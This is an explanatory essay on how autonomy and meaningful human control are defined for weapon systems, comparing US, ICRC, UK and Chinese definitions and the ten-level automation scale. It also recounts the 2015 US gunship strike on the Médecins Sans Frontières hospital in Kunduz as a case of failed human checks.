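# Meaningful Human Control and "Full Autonomy" in Weapon Systems

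## What counts as autonomy and control in a weapon

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator once someone has activated it. Selecting a target means determining which object to attack, and engaging it means applying force to it. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives examples including mines, guns that defend ships against incoming missiles, similar systems that protect tanks, and some loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area until they dive on a target. Except for mines, militaries mostly use these weapons against missiles, radars or warships, in places without civilians and under the supervision of an operator who can intervene.

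The present dispute is about loosening those limits as militaries use artificial intelligence in targeting and widen the range of targets and places. States have discussed new rules in Geneva for more than a decade under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Anews reported that the treaty's latest review conference gave the experts a further mandate for 2027 and 2028 and left open whether the result will be legally binding. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which now also calls itself the Department of War) and the AI company Anthropic clashed over the use of Anthropic's model Claude in "fully autonomous" weapons. People in these arguments often mean different things by the same words, a recurring complaint in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. A single imaginary attack is enough to clarify most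 of these terms.

### One attack on an enemy radar

Suppose an enemy radar in a valley guides anti-aircraft missiles, and a commander wants it destroyed before aircraft fly through. Military staffs break such an attack into steps, called the targeting cycle or, informally, the kill chain. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) set out the steps in US doctrine for "dynamic" targeting, the pursuit of targets that turn up too late for the planned schedule of strikes. The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, a reference page for soldiers, lists them as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. "Fix" mostly means identifying and locating the object, and "target" is the step where someone selects it for attack.

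For the radar, the steps might go like this:

- **Find.** A receiver on a surveillance aircraft picks up radar pulses from the valley.
- **Identify.** Analysts compare the frequency and rhythm of the pulses with a library of known emitters, work out the position, and satisfy themselves that this is the missile radar and not the weather radar of a nearby airfield. Allies care about where this check falls. In a reservation to the targeting doctrine of NATO (2016), Italy insisted that in dynamic targeting the positive identification of the target belongs to the "fix" step.
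- **Track.** The radar sits on a truck, so somebody has to keep a sensor on it.
- **Select.** Staff check the object against the rules of engagement (orders stating when, where, against whom and with what force a unit may act) and against the list of places that nobody may strike. They pick a weapon, and the commander settles on this radar as the target.
- **Engage.** The weapon flies out and strikes.
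- **Assess.** Someone works out whether the radar fell silent because the strike destroyed it or because its crew switched it off.

Machines can do some of the work at every step, but the debate over autonomy is about selecting and engaging targets. For those two steps, the human decision can come at any of at least four points.

A person can choose the specific object to attack. For example, an officer picks out a particular radar, loads its position and pulse pattern into a missile, and fires. The missile steers itself and homes in on the radar's emissions, but it attacks what the officer chose. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) classifies this as a semi-autonomous weapon system because it engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A semi-autonomous weapon may still acquire, track and identify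 potential targets, cue them to the operator, rank the selected ones and time the shot, provided that the operator decides which of them to attack.

A person can instead approve a strike that software proposes. A drone detects the emitter with its own software, classifies it as a missile radar and shows it on a screen with a request to fire, which goes ahead only if an officer agrees. The US class is still semi-autonomous, and people describe both arrangements as having a human "in the loop", but the class alone doesn't show whether the officer chose the target or approved it. An officer who chose the radar knows how the case for attacking it was put together, whereas one who approves a request judges a case that software assembled, possibly in seconds, and is exposed to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

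If the officer has only a veto, the drone may attack any emitter that matches its instructions unless the officer, who is watching, calls the attack off. This is an operator-supervised weapon, with a human "on the loop". The Department of Defense requires that operators of such weapons be able to stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. How useful the veto is depends on how much time the officer has between seeing the target on the screen and the strike, and on whether the radio link holds.

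In other cases, the person only launches the weapon. An officer sends a loitering munition into the valley with a description of the radar's pulses and a time limit, and cannot recall it. The munition circles, then dives on the first emitter that fits the description. The officer has chosen a kind of radar, an area and a length of time, but nobody has chosen the particular truck it hits. People call this "out of the loop", and the weapon is autonomous with no supervision after launch. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, attacks radars in roughly this way, and Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

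For the Department of Defense, a "specific target group" must be a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a general class or a particular model. An operator who chooses "the radar on that hill" has therefore selected a target, but one who chooses "any radar of this model in the valley" has not. The US classification depends mostly on this distinction, which is less clear than it looks. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may now search for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, or whether the human selection lapsed when the formation broke up.

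Homing missiles raise a similar difficulty. Some switch on their seekers only after launch, so they find their own target at the end of the flight. The Department of Defense still counts such a missile as semi-autonomous if it relies on tactics that "maximize the probability" that only the chosen target is in the seeker's view when it switches on. The definition doesn't specify how high that probability must be. The same missile could thus be semi-autonomous when an officer fires it at a radar whose position is known, but autonomous when the officer fires it into an area to search for a target.

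A weapon's class therefore depends on both the weapon itself and how it is used. For example, the US company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", and Just Security reports that they can carry out the whole mission by themselves. But in a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said that the operator makes the final decision on each engagement, which would put the human "in" the loop.

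The loop terms are less precise than the US classes. Just Security only roughly equates "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with operator-supervised ones. The Pentagon's own use of the terms also varies. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, unpublished targeting doctrine from April 2026 describes "in the loop" systems as those in which a human initiates actions, and contrasts them with systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor. The drone that asks permission is hard to place under that wording, because the software starts the process and the officer completes it.

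### "Automated" and "autonomous"

One option is to reserve "autonomous" for more sophisticated machines. On this view, an automated weapon follows a fixed rule, as cruise control holds a car at a set speed, while an autonomous one works out for itself what to do. Some official definitions lean towards this view. Canada's defence department, for example, has used one that requires a system to compose and choose among courses of action based on its understanding of the world, itself and the situation. A munition that dives on the first signal in a set frequency band would not count as autonomous under that definition.

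The munition meets other definitions of autonomy. The ICRC (2019) describes autonomous systems as operating without human intervention, based on interaction with their environment, and a munition that senses a pulse and dives on it does that. There is also no obvious point at which added sophistication would turn an automated weapon into an autonomous one. Designers could give the munition a rule to ignore emitters near the airfield, then a rule to prefer the stronger of two signals, then one to resume circling if the signal stops, then an image classifier to check for a truck. Each addition would make its behaviour more complex and harder to predict, but none is the step at which automation ends. A 2019 ICRC report, quoted in Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, found "no clear technical distinction between automated and autonomous systems".

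*A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) traces how diplomats in Geneva have discussed the same question. In 2014 some experts wanted autonomy to be measurable by objective criteria, such as a machine's capacity to perceive its environment. By 2018 the group was warning in its report against a general threshold based on technical criteria alone. Autonomy is a spectrum, people's understanding of it shifts as technology advances, and one weapon can have different degrees of it in different functions. The radar munition might navigate by itself but need a person to choose its target, or choose its target by itself but need a person to navigate.

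Taddeo and Blanchard found twelve definitions of autonomous weapons from states and international organisations, dating from 2012 to 2020. The definitions differ partly for political reasons. Taddeo and Blanchard cite a warning from the UN's disarmament research institute that supporters and opponents of these weapons will each seek a definition that serves their own aims. For example, a government that owns radar-hunting drones has a reason to prefer a definition that excludes them.

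The ICRC and the Pentagon both avoid the technical problem by defining autonomy by what the weapon does without a person. In its earlier definition, the ICRC (2016) called selecting and attacking targets the "critical functions", and read "select" broadly to include searching, detecting, identifying and tracking. The current version adds that, after activation, sensor readings trigger the strike when they match a generalised "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle. A weapon that is autonomous only in navigating, or in locking on to a target that someone has already defined, does not qualify. A functional definition groups very different machines together. The ICRC counts an anti-personnel mine as autonomous even though it needs no computer, while the Pentagon's directive excludes mines from its scope. A commander therefore learns little about how dangerous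 or reliable a weapon is from knowing that it is autonomous in this sense.

### What the law asks, and of whom

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, applies to the attack on the radar at whatever stage a human makes the decision. Three of its duties matter most here.

Distinction requires the attacker to direct force only at combatants and military objectives. A military radar is easy to classify because it is a military objective by its nature. An airport radar that the enemy air force has begun to use is harder, because it becomes a military objective only through that use, and its pulses may be the same as before. The ICRC argues that generalised target profiles are poorly suited to such cases and even less suited to people, because a person's protection can change quickly, for instance when a soldier surrenders.

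Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects the civilian harm to be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. A family sheltering beside the truck does not automatically make the strike unlawful. Someone has to weigh the expected harm to them against the military advantage of destroying the radar at that moment, and the answer may be different an hour later.

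The rule on precautions in attack requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians. They must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose a weapon and a time that reduce civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

These duties fall on people. An earlier edition of the same paper, the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), notes that the law addresses some precautions expressly to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Those who plan, decide upon or execute attacks must judge whether the attacks are lawful, and they remain accountable for that judgement. The ICRC also rejects the idea that weapons make the "decision" to attack, arguing that a human always decides to launch.

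If launching is the only human act, the officer's job is harder because all the legal judgement has to happen before launch. On the ICRC's reading, the officer with the loitering munition must be satisfied that every strike it might make would be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole time it is active, allowing for foreseeable changes. This is feasible for an hour over an empty valley, but much less so for a day over a town. The ICRC accepts that the law does not mention autonomous weapons by name, and governments disagree about whether new rules are needed.

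"Full autonomy" has two senses. In the absolute sense, a machine sets its own aims and acts under no human direction. In the functional sense, the machine only needs no human action between activation and strike. The loitering munition over the valley is fully autonomous in the functional sense but far from it in the absolute sense. Many governments and campaigners respond to full autonomy by demanding meaningful human control, which means that people keep enough knowledge of each use of force, influence over it and responsibility for it for their control to be real.

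The cases that follow bear on three questions. The first is whether full autonomy, in either sense, is a coherent standard that a weapon could meet or fail. The second is whether the trained soldier is a fair comparison. A soldier who walks into the valley with explosives also acts within training, rules of engagement and a commander's intent. If those limits do not make the soldier a mere instrument, it is not obvious what similar limits show about a machine. The third is what the threshold for deployment should be, meaning how much freedom to select and engage targets should count when a government approves a weapon for use.

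## The claim that no system is fully autonomous

In 2011 the British defence ministry concluded that no unmanned aircraft in service or in development was autonomous. A year later a US advisory board made the broader claim that no system is fully autonomous. The ministry thought machines were not yet capable enough, while the board thought the concept of full autonomy was mistaken however capable machines became. If the board is right, "full autonomy" cannot be used as a test for classifying weapons, and a law against fully autonomous weapons would not prohibit any weapon.

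### Britain's test: understanding intent

The British conclusion appears in the UK Ministry of Defence's *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), a doctrine note meant to stimulate debate. It defines an automated system as one that responds to its sensors by following pre-defined rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. It defines an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". Such a system uses that understanding and its perception of its surroundings to choose among courses of action without depending on human oversight, although people may still oversee it. Its overall activity will be predictable, but its individual actions may not be.

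The ministry set a very high bar for autonomy. It said that autonomous systems would "in effect, be self-aware" and would have to understand a situation as well as a human does. By this standard, an aircraft that flew a mission from take-off to landing without human intervention was only "fully automated". The ministry expected companies to describe increasingly complex machines as autonomous, but held that these were still automated as long as they followed rules and lacked human-level understanding.

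Oddly, the loitering munition that circles a valley and dives on the first matching radar is merely automated under this definition, however little the officer has to do with the strike. The ministry also classed as automated Phalanx, a gun that shoots down incoming missiles, and a related system that defended bases in Afghanistan against rockets and mortar shells. It accepted that both could fire automatically because people would react too slowly. It also thought that moving from a drone that reports targets to one that fires based on its own sensors was "only a small technical step". In its view, this would be lawful if the drone's control system could properly apply the law of armed conflict, which it expected to be very difficult. But such a drone would still not be autonomous in the ministry's sense, because the definition depends on how well the machine understands its situation, not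 on whether a person decides on the strike.

Image classifiers of the kind now common in drones also fit neither of the two British categories well. Such a classifier learns from examples, and nobody can write down its rules in a form that would let a commander predict each output, but it doesn't understand intent either. In 2011 the ministry reported a rough consensus that artificial intelligence was 5 to 15 years away, which would mean 2026 at the latest. The ministry gave no test for "understanding" intent, so it is unclear how anyone would establish that a machine understood a commander's intent.

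### The Defense Science Board's denial

The US claim had a different purpose. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) is advice to the Pentagon, not official policy. The Pentagon had asked the Board's task force to find ways to use autonomy more aggressively. The task force found that the word "autonomy" made some military leaders imagine computers acting without control, and that this fear was slowing adoption. It responded that there are no fully autonomous machines, "just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers, sailors, airmen or Marines". It argued that people supervise every system to some degree and that the best results come from people and machines working together.

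The Board meant this as reassurance, though out of context it could be read as scepticism about autonomy. Its later *Summer Study on Autonomy* urged the Pentagon to adopt the technology faster. The 2012 report is mostly about designing unmanned vehicles in general, including survey aircraft, submarines and satellites, and does not propose a legal test for weapons.

The Board defined autonomy as a capability that lets a particular action of a system be automatic or, "within programmed boundaries", self-governing. It adopted the economist Herbert Simon's principle that a program's actions depend on its information, its computing time and the limits of its algorithms. Designers therefore fix how independent a vehicle can be. But if autonomy has boundaries by definition, the claim that no system has unbounded autonomy depends partly on how the Board chose to use the word.

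"Supervised" can also describe very different levels of control. An officer who watches a screen with a finger on a stop button is supervising a weapon. If the officer launched a munition an hour ago and cannot recall it, it is supervised only in the sense that people wrote its software and chose where to send it. The Board's phrase "to some degree" covers both cases, although most of the debate is about the difference between them.

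The comparison with soldiers is less reassuring than the Board intended. A soldier on patrol may decide alone, in a second, whether to shoot someone. If that soldier isn't fully autonomous, a machine that makes the same decision alone may not be either, but people who object to machines making that decision will object just as much.

### The argument in steps

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (2013), took up the Board's claim and supplied much of the reasoning behind it. Put in order, the argument runs like this:

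1. Autonomy is always freedom from someone, in some task, in some environment.
2. People give every weapon its task.
3. So "fully" doesn't name a point that any weapon could reach.

Bradshaw and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "autonomy". Self-sufficiency is the ability to manage without help, and self-directedness is freedom from outside control. Autonomy is relative because a machine can have a lot of one and little of the other. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA allowed, because a mistake would have been so expensive that a large team of engineers managed them closely. By contrast, nobody can call back the radar-hunting munition, even though it may be unable to tell a missile radar from a decoy that sends out the same pulses. There is no obvious way to combine self-sufficiency and self-directedness into a single amount of autonomy.

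Competence also depends on the setting. A home thermostat works by itself for years, but it would be useless outdoors in an Antarctic winter. Bradshaw and colleagues make the same point about people with the example of a US Navy SEAL, who looks highly autonomous but depends on a team, which in turn depends on the wider mission. No machine or person can perform well in every task and situation. In the University of Colorado's summary, *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, the last myth is the belief that full autonomy is possible and always desirable.

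The premise about tasks is that even the most independent munition carries out a plan made by people. Engineers decide what the weapon can detect and how it responds, and a commander decides when and where to use it.

Both premises are plausible, but the conclusion follows only if "fully" means free from everyone, in every task, everywhere. Autonomy can be relative and still complete, just as a fuel tank can be full even though a bigger tank would hold more. For example, a weapon can be fully autonomous from its operator in selecting and engaging targets within the area where the operator sends it. The British ministry used "fully automated" in this way when it specified the mission from take-off to landing. The argument therefore shows that "fully autonomous" is incomplete until someone specifies from whom, in which tasks and where, but not that the phrase is meaningless.

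The premise that people give weapons their tasks also does not establish that people control the results, because a weapon can receive its task from a person and still do something that person never wanted. The UK Ministry of Defence held that legal responsibility stays with the last person to order an activity, but noted that this assumes the system keeps behaving predictably after the order. It expected predictability to fall as missions and surroundings became more complex, so it wanted someone to keep supervising long missions.

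### Ten levels of automation

Another way to defend the word "fully" is to treat it as the top of a scale. The best-known scale has ten levels and dates back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) gave the scale its familiar form in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. At level 1 the human does everything. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the human approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first and tells the human progressively less, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

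In the attack on the radar, a drone that asks permission to fire is at level 5 of the scale, one that attacks unless an officer stops it is at level 6, and the munition that nobody can recall is at or near level 10. The scale would therefore give "fully autonomous" a definite meaning.

The Defense Science Board reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of levels of autonomy and recommended abandoning such scales. It objected mainly to how the armed services had used them. Sheridan's levels described who was doing what at a given moment, but the services had turned them into development plans, as though each vehicle had one level and engineers should aim to raise it. A vehicle performs several functions at once, and the division of work between person and machine differs for each. A drone may navigate at level 10 while its targeting is at level 5, and both levels may change when it turns for home.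 The Board thought plans organised around the machine's level had produced brittle designs, which needed extra staff to handle situations the designers had not foreseen.

Bradshaw and colleagues add that levels of autonomy can't always be ranked. For example, one weapon might be allowed to attack any of three named radars without approval, while another might be allowed to search a whole valley for targets but need approval for each strike. The first has more freedom to engage but less to search, so it is hard to say which has the higher level of autonomy. They also object that a single scale can give the same number to very different kinds of work, such as steering round a hill and choosing whom to attack.

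Parasuraman and colleagues had already answered part of this criticism. Their model distinguishes types of automation as well as levels, so designers can rate each function separately. They also stress that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. But even a separate rating for targeting doesn't account for the circumstances in which the weapon is used. A weapon that chooses targets at level 10 has the same rating whether it operates for an hour over an empty valley or for a week over a city.

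### What each kind of ban would cover

Official definitions differ widely in how much a machine must be able to do to meet them. Wyatt's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?* compares several, including China's 2018 definition and that of Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that is part of the campaign against these weapons. Lundgren and Wood's *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a draft dated November 2026, quotes the wording that the Geneva experts agreed this year for lethal weapons. The radar-hunting munition is a useful test case for these definitions.

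| Definition | What the weapon must be or do | Does the munition count? |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Defense, 2023 | Select and engage targets without further operator action once activated | Yes |
| Geneva experts, 2026 | Identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operating it | Yes, if the strike can kill |
| Reaching Critical Will | Operate without meaningful human control | Depends whether choosing the area and time is enough control |
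| UK, 2011 | Understand higher-level intent and choose its own course of action | No |
| China, 2018 | Be lethal, free of human control for the whole task, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to learn beyond human expectations | No |

China's definition is close to the absolute sense of full autonomy, in which a machine sets its own aims. In April 2018, China announced support for a ban on using such weapons, and the campaigners at first saw this as a victory. But as Wyatt points out, a state is very unlikely to field a weapon it cannot switch off, and the law already forbids weapons that cannot distinguish between targets. A ban using this definition would still allow almost everything armed forces are developing, including weapons that attack by themselves while an operator watches.

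A ban on weapons that are fully autonomous in the absolute sense wouldn't require any government to give up a weapon it wants, either. A commander who wants the radar destroyed doesn't want a munition that might decide to do something else. Lundgren and Wood argue that a weapon able to rewrite its own programming in the field would already be illegal, because nobody could establish in advance, as legal review requires, that its use would be lawful. The ban might still be worth having as a precaution.

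Lundgren and Wood make the same charge against Taddeo and Blanchard's 2022 definition, that it covers only weapons that would be illegal anyway. This charge is too strong, because the definition requires a machine to change its internal states in pursuit of a goal, which a fairly ordinary computer program does. Taddeo and Blanchard say that the machine "may" also be able to change the rules by which it operates, but they don't require this.

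The British definition is slightly weaker than the absolute sense, because a machine that understands a commander's intent still has a commander. A person gives it an aim and it works out the means, as a good subordinate would. Armed forces have obvious reasons to want such a machine. The ministry expected less and less human intervention between an order for a mission and its execution, and the Defense Science Board wanted more research on machine planning and natural language understanding. A ban on autonomy in the British sense could therefore have a practical effect one day.

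It would do little about weapons closer to being built. The ministry's 2017 doctrine, which Lundgren and Wood quote, kept the requirement to understand higher-level intent and added that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. The campaign group Article 36 replied, in *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control*, that the promise would be very welcome if the definition were less far-fetched. It argued that Britain had defined the problem as machines that may never exist, and so had avoided discussing systems in which computers repeatedly choose targets. Doctrine from 2022 has a less strict definition and a narrower promise about armed autonomous aircraft.

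A ban on weapons that are fully autonomous in the functional sense, in which nobody has to act after activation, would by contrast cover too much. Read literally, it would prohibit weapons that armed forces have relied on for decades, such as the guns that defend ships against missiles arriving too fast for a person to respond.

### The critics' reply

Most critics of autonomous weapons can fairly say that the Board's argument doesn't apply to them, because they never meant a machine with its own aims. Lundgren and Wood find that the Pentagon, the International Committee of the Red Cross, Human Rights Watch and many scholars all use some version of the functional definition. That definition is coherent, and someone can apply it by checking whether a weapon needs any human action after activation to choose a target and strike. The radar-hunting munition needs none, and telling its critics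 that engineers wrote its software doesn't address their worry.

They can also answer the point about older weapons by saying that a treaty can define autonomous weapons broadly, prohibit only some of them, and set conditions for the rest. Lundgren and Wood agree that a broad definition is useful for the most basic rules. This seems the best reply available, but it changes the purpose of the phrase "fully autonomous", which now identifies the weapons the treaty covers. Other criteria have to determine which of those weapons are prohibited.

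Campaigners have not always distinguished a weapon's functional autonomy from a lack of human control. Reaching Critical Will describes killer robots as fully autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that operate without meaningful human control. But a weapon can be fully autonomous in the functional sense while an officer keeps considerable control by choosing the place, time and target. Wyatt objects that weapons don't simply have or lack autonomy, and prefers to ask how far the machine controls each critical function in an attack. That is an improvement, although two weapons that control the same functions can still pose very different risks.

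### Target, area and time

One munition might search 10 square kilometres of empty valley for a radar for one hour, while another might search 50 square kilometres of a town for 48 hours. Both are fully autonomous in the functional sense because they select and engage targets without any human action after launch.

If objects that wrongly match the target description appear at an average rate of *r* per square kilometre per hour, the expected number of false matches over an area *A* and a time *T* is *r* × *A* × *T*. If *r* is 0.001, the expected number per mission is 0.01 for the munition over the valley, or one in a hundred missions, and 2.4 for the munition over the town. These figures are invented. A munition with one warhead can strike only once, but the same software with the same error rate has 240 times as many opportunities to go wrong over the town.

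In reality *r* would also vary with the type of target. Few civilian objects emit the pulses of a missile radar, but many civilians look like fighters, and a fighter who surrenders may look much as he did a moment earlier. Lundgren and Wood consider machines generally more reliable at identifying vehicles and other equipment than at judging whether a person is a combatant. They think weapons that can attack only objects are easier to justify, even when people are inside them.

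Lundgren and Wood propose a base definition that drafters add to as each purpose requires, rather than one definition that suits every purpose. The base definition covers machine-based weapons that, when working properly, can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time. For example, a rule about weapons that hunt people would specify anti-personnel weapons, and a rule about finding targets would name that step of the targeting cycle. Lundgren and Wood discuss ten such additions, including lethality, movement, swarming and the weapon's level of autonomy. Specifying the level of autonomy raises some of the same problems as the ten-level scale, although tying the level to named functions avoids some of them.

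None of the ten items on Lundgren and Wood's list is the size of the area or the length of the search. They don't claim that the list is complete, so a drafter could add both. But people often choose the area and time for each use of a weapon. A commander can give the same munition one hour on Monday and twelve on Tuesday without changing its design. A definition can describe a weapon that accepts such limits, but whoever approves or launches the weapon has to set them.

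The base definition says "machine-based" to exclude soldiers, whom the Defense Science Board used as a comparison. Lundgren and Wood note that modern armed forces think of themselves as systems made up of smaller systems, including individual combatants. Combatants can select and engage targets without further input, so a broad enough definition would count a soldier as an autonomous weapon system. Lundgren and Wood regard this result as useless for regulation, and "machine-based" avoids it. But the term excludes soldiers by what they are made of, without identifying any difference in how they choose whom to attack. A rifleman alone on a hillside passes the same functional test as the munition, even though, as the Board said, no soldier is fully autonomous. Whether soldiers and munitions differ in a way that matters depends on how an army directs and limits the people it sends to fight.

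## The trained soldier as a standard: rules of engagement and the Kunduz hospital strike

Armies set most limits on a soldier's use of force before any fighting starts. In training, soldiers learn how to use a weapon and what the law forbids. An instructor can certify someone for a particular job, such as directing aircraft onto targets, only after watching them do it to a set standard. Orders define what a unit should achieve, rules of engagement define when it may use force, and military courts can punish soldiers who ignore either.

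### How an army gives a unit bounded freedom

Many Western armies call their approach mission command. Leaders tell subordinates what to achieve and how much risk to accept, and leave them to work out the method. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea back some 150 years to the Prussian army. The most important element is the commander's intent, which Australian doctrine defines as a "clear and concise expression of the operation's purpose, method and end state". Subordinates rely on it when the plan no longer fits the situation, and the same doctrine requires them to use initiative. Armies that claim to follow mission command apply it quite differently in practice.

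Rules of engagement limit this freedom. US rules depend heavily on three ideas. Positive identification means reasonable certainty that a person or object is a lawful military target. A hostile act is an attack on one's own forces or on people they are protecting. Hostile intent is the threat of an imminent attack. A man who aims a rocket launcher at a patrol shows hostile intent before he fires.

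Commanders can also set a general level of permission, as in air defence, where the practice began. Under "weapons hold", a unit may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at targets it has identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", it may fire at anything it has not identified as friendly. This last setting lets a unit fire when it is unsure what a target is, so it suits an empty sky much better than a street. The law of armed conflict still applies.

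To see how these limits work together, suppose a brigade plans to bomb the enemy radar in the valley at dawn and wants to stop its crew from driving it away overnight. The brigade's order goes to a battalion, then to a company, and each commander turns it into a smaller task for the next. A platoon of about 30 soldiers is told to block the road at a bridge from 9 pm to 6 am. The company commander adds that she intends the radar to still be in the valley at dawn and the villagers to be unharmed. The platoon is at weapons tight. It may not fire into the village clinic, and it needs the battalion's approval to call in artillery within 500 metres of any house.

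At midnight a scout tells the lieutenant that trucks can ford the river a kilometre upstream. The order mentions only the bridge, but the radar could also escape by the ford, so the lieutenant sends a squad there and reports the change.

At 2 am a private at the ford sees two men on a roof with a long tube. It could be a rocket launcher, but he can't identify it as one, and the men haven't attacked or aimed at anyone. He holds his fire and tells his squad leader, who watches through a better sight as the men fit the tube to a water tank. An hour later a truck approaches without lights, and its passenger shoots at the squad. This is a hostile act, so the private shoots back without asking permission. When the passenger drops his rifle and raises his hands, the private has to stop. The squad leader reports the shooting, and an officer will later ask whether it followed the rules.

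The private, not anyone at brigade headquarters, chose the man in the truck as a target. But orders and rules from above determined where the private was, why he was there and when he could shoot.

### How a US crew came to fire on a hospital

The Taliban captured Kunduz, a city of 300,000 people in northern Afghanistan, on 28 September 2015. US Special Forces and Afghan units fought back into the city two nights later and occupied the provincial police chief's compound. They expected to stay for 24 hours, but they were still there on the evening of 2 October, after almost four days of fighting with little rest. That night an Afghan unit planned to raid a building about 500 metres away that belonged to the National Directorate of Security, Afghanistan's intelligence service. The US commander on the ground believed the Taliban held it. A trauma hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF,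 or Doctors Without Borders) was roughly 400 metres beyond that building.

The most detailed public account of what followed is U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016). Major General William Hickman led the investigation, and U.S. Central Command released the report with redactions in April 2016.

An AC-130U gunship, a large aircraft with guns that fire from its side, took off 69 minutes early because the ground force urgently needed support. Its crew left without the usual briefing or any charts showing protected sites. Headquarters emailed a file with the hospital's location, but the aircraft's data link failed before the file arrived, and nobody at headquarters checked that the crew had it. Over Kunduz, a threat from the ground forced the aircraft into a position where its sensors were less accurate.

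The Afghans gave the US commander the coordinates of the intelligence building, and his controller, the soldier who directs aircraft from the ground, read them to the crew. The coordinates were correct, but the aircraft's camera pointed at an open field about 330 metres from the building. The crew looked for something more like a target and found a large compound 300 metres to the southwest, which was the hospital. The navigator asked whether this was the objective. The commander checked with the Afghans, and within 15 seconds the controller said yes. That answer did little to confirm the target, because neither the commander nor the controller could see either building, and the crew had not told them the coordinates of the compound on their screen.

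The navigator then reported nine men in the compound. The controller replied at once that the Taliban controlled the compound and that the nine were therefore hostile. The crew had seen the men walking about but had seen no weapons.

The crew nearly caught the mistake. When the aircraft moved directly over the city, a sensor operator re-entered the coordinates, and the camera settled on a different compound, the real target. He told the crew that he wanted to be completely sure before they declared anyone hostile. The navigator acknowledged this but told the controller that the coordinates led to an open field, which was no longer true, and asked for a description instead.

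The reply described an outer wall, several buildings and an arched gate on the north side. This matched the hospital better than the intended target, the intelligence building, because the hospital had a covered vehicle entrance on its north side, while the intelligence building's only vehicle gate was on the south. One crew member later wrote that they had known "with 100% certainty" that they were looking at the right compound.

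The purpose of the attack was also unclear. The controller asked the crew to "soften" the target for the Afghan force. When they asked what he meant, he said the commander wanted to "destroy targets of all opportunity that may impede partner forces' success". One crew member took this to mean "you find bad things and you shoot them". The sensor operator complained that the controller was being very vague.

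The controller gave self-defence of friendly forces as the legal basis for the order to strike. The commander later told investigators he had believed enemy fire was pinning down the Afghan convoy on its way to the raid. But the convoy was still near the airfield, about 9 kilometres from its objective. The gunship's crew could see it and had seen nobody attack it. They asked the controller to confirm that the target was a large T-shaped building. He did, and they opened fire at 2.08 am.

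The aircraft's crew fired 211 rounds over 30 minutes. MSF began phoning US officials at 2.19 am. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan gives both 2.25 and 2.33 as the time when a special operations headquarters realised what the aircraft was hitting. The order to cease fire did not reach the crew until 2.38.

The investigators counted at least 30 dead and 37 wounded. Doctors Without Borders (2016) reported 42 dead, including 14 of its staff. According to U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, the US government relied mainly on Doctors Without Borders for casualty figures and had not verified them independently.

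### The checks that failed and the people who were responsible

Any of several checks could have prevented the strike. The hospital had been on the US military's no-strike list for almost a year, and MSF had sent the hospital's location again on 29 September. At least 35 people received the coordinates by email. The crew could have compared the compound's coordinates with the list by calling their operations centre, or read the coordinates to the ground commander, who would have seen that they differed from his own. The crew did radio the coordinates to headquarters a minute before firing, but nobody acknowledged the message.

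The commander also had no authority to order the strike. Only the head of the NATO mission could approve fire to prepare the way for an Afghan assault. Firing in self-defence didn't require that approval, but it did require a hostile act or hostile intent, and U.S. Forces-Afghanistan found that the crew had watched the hospital for 68 minutes and seen neither from it. The investigators thought a red cross or red crescent on the building might have prevented the attack. The hospital had two MSF flags on its roof but no internationally recognised medical symbol.

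The people involved in the Kunduz strike had plenty of time to ask more questions. The gunship had recently refuelled, the target was stationary and the convoy was in no danger. Several people had doubts, but nobody acted on them firmly enough. The problem was therefore not speed, which is often the focus of debates about autonomous weapons.

Hickman also found failures in training and command. The crew had flown only one combat mission together, and several had struggled in training. The controller had no previous mission experience. Higher headquarters had never given the ground commander a clear written order or statement of intent. It had approved a slide presentation for a 24-hour operation and did not reassess the risk when the operation stretched to four days.

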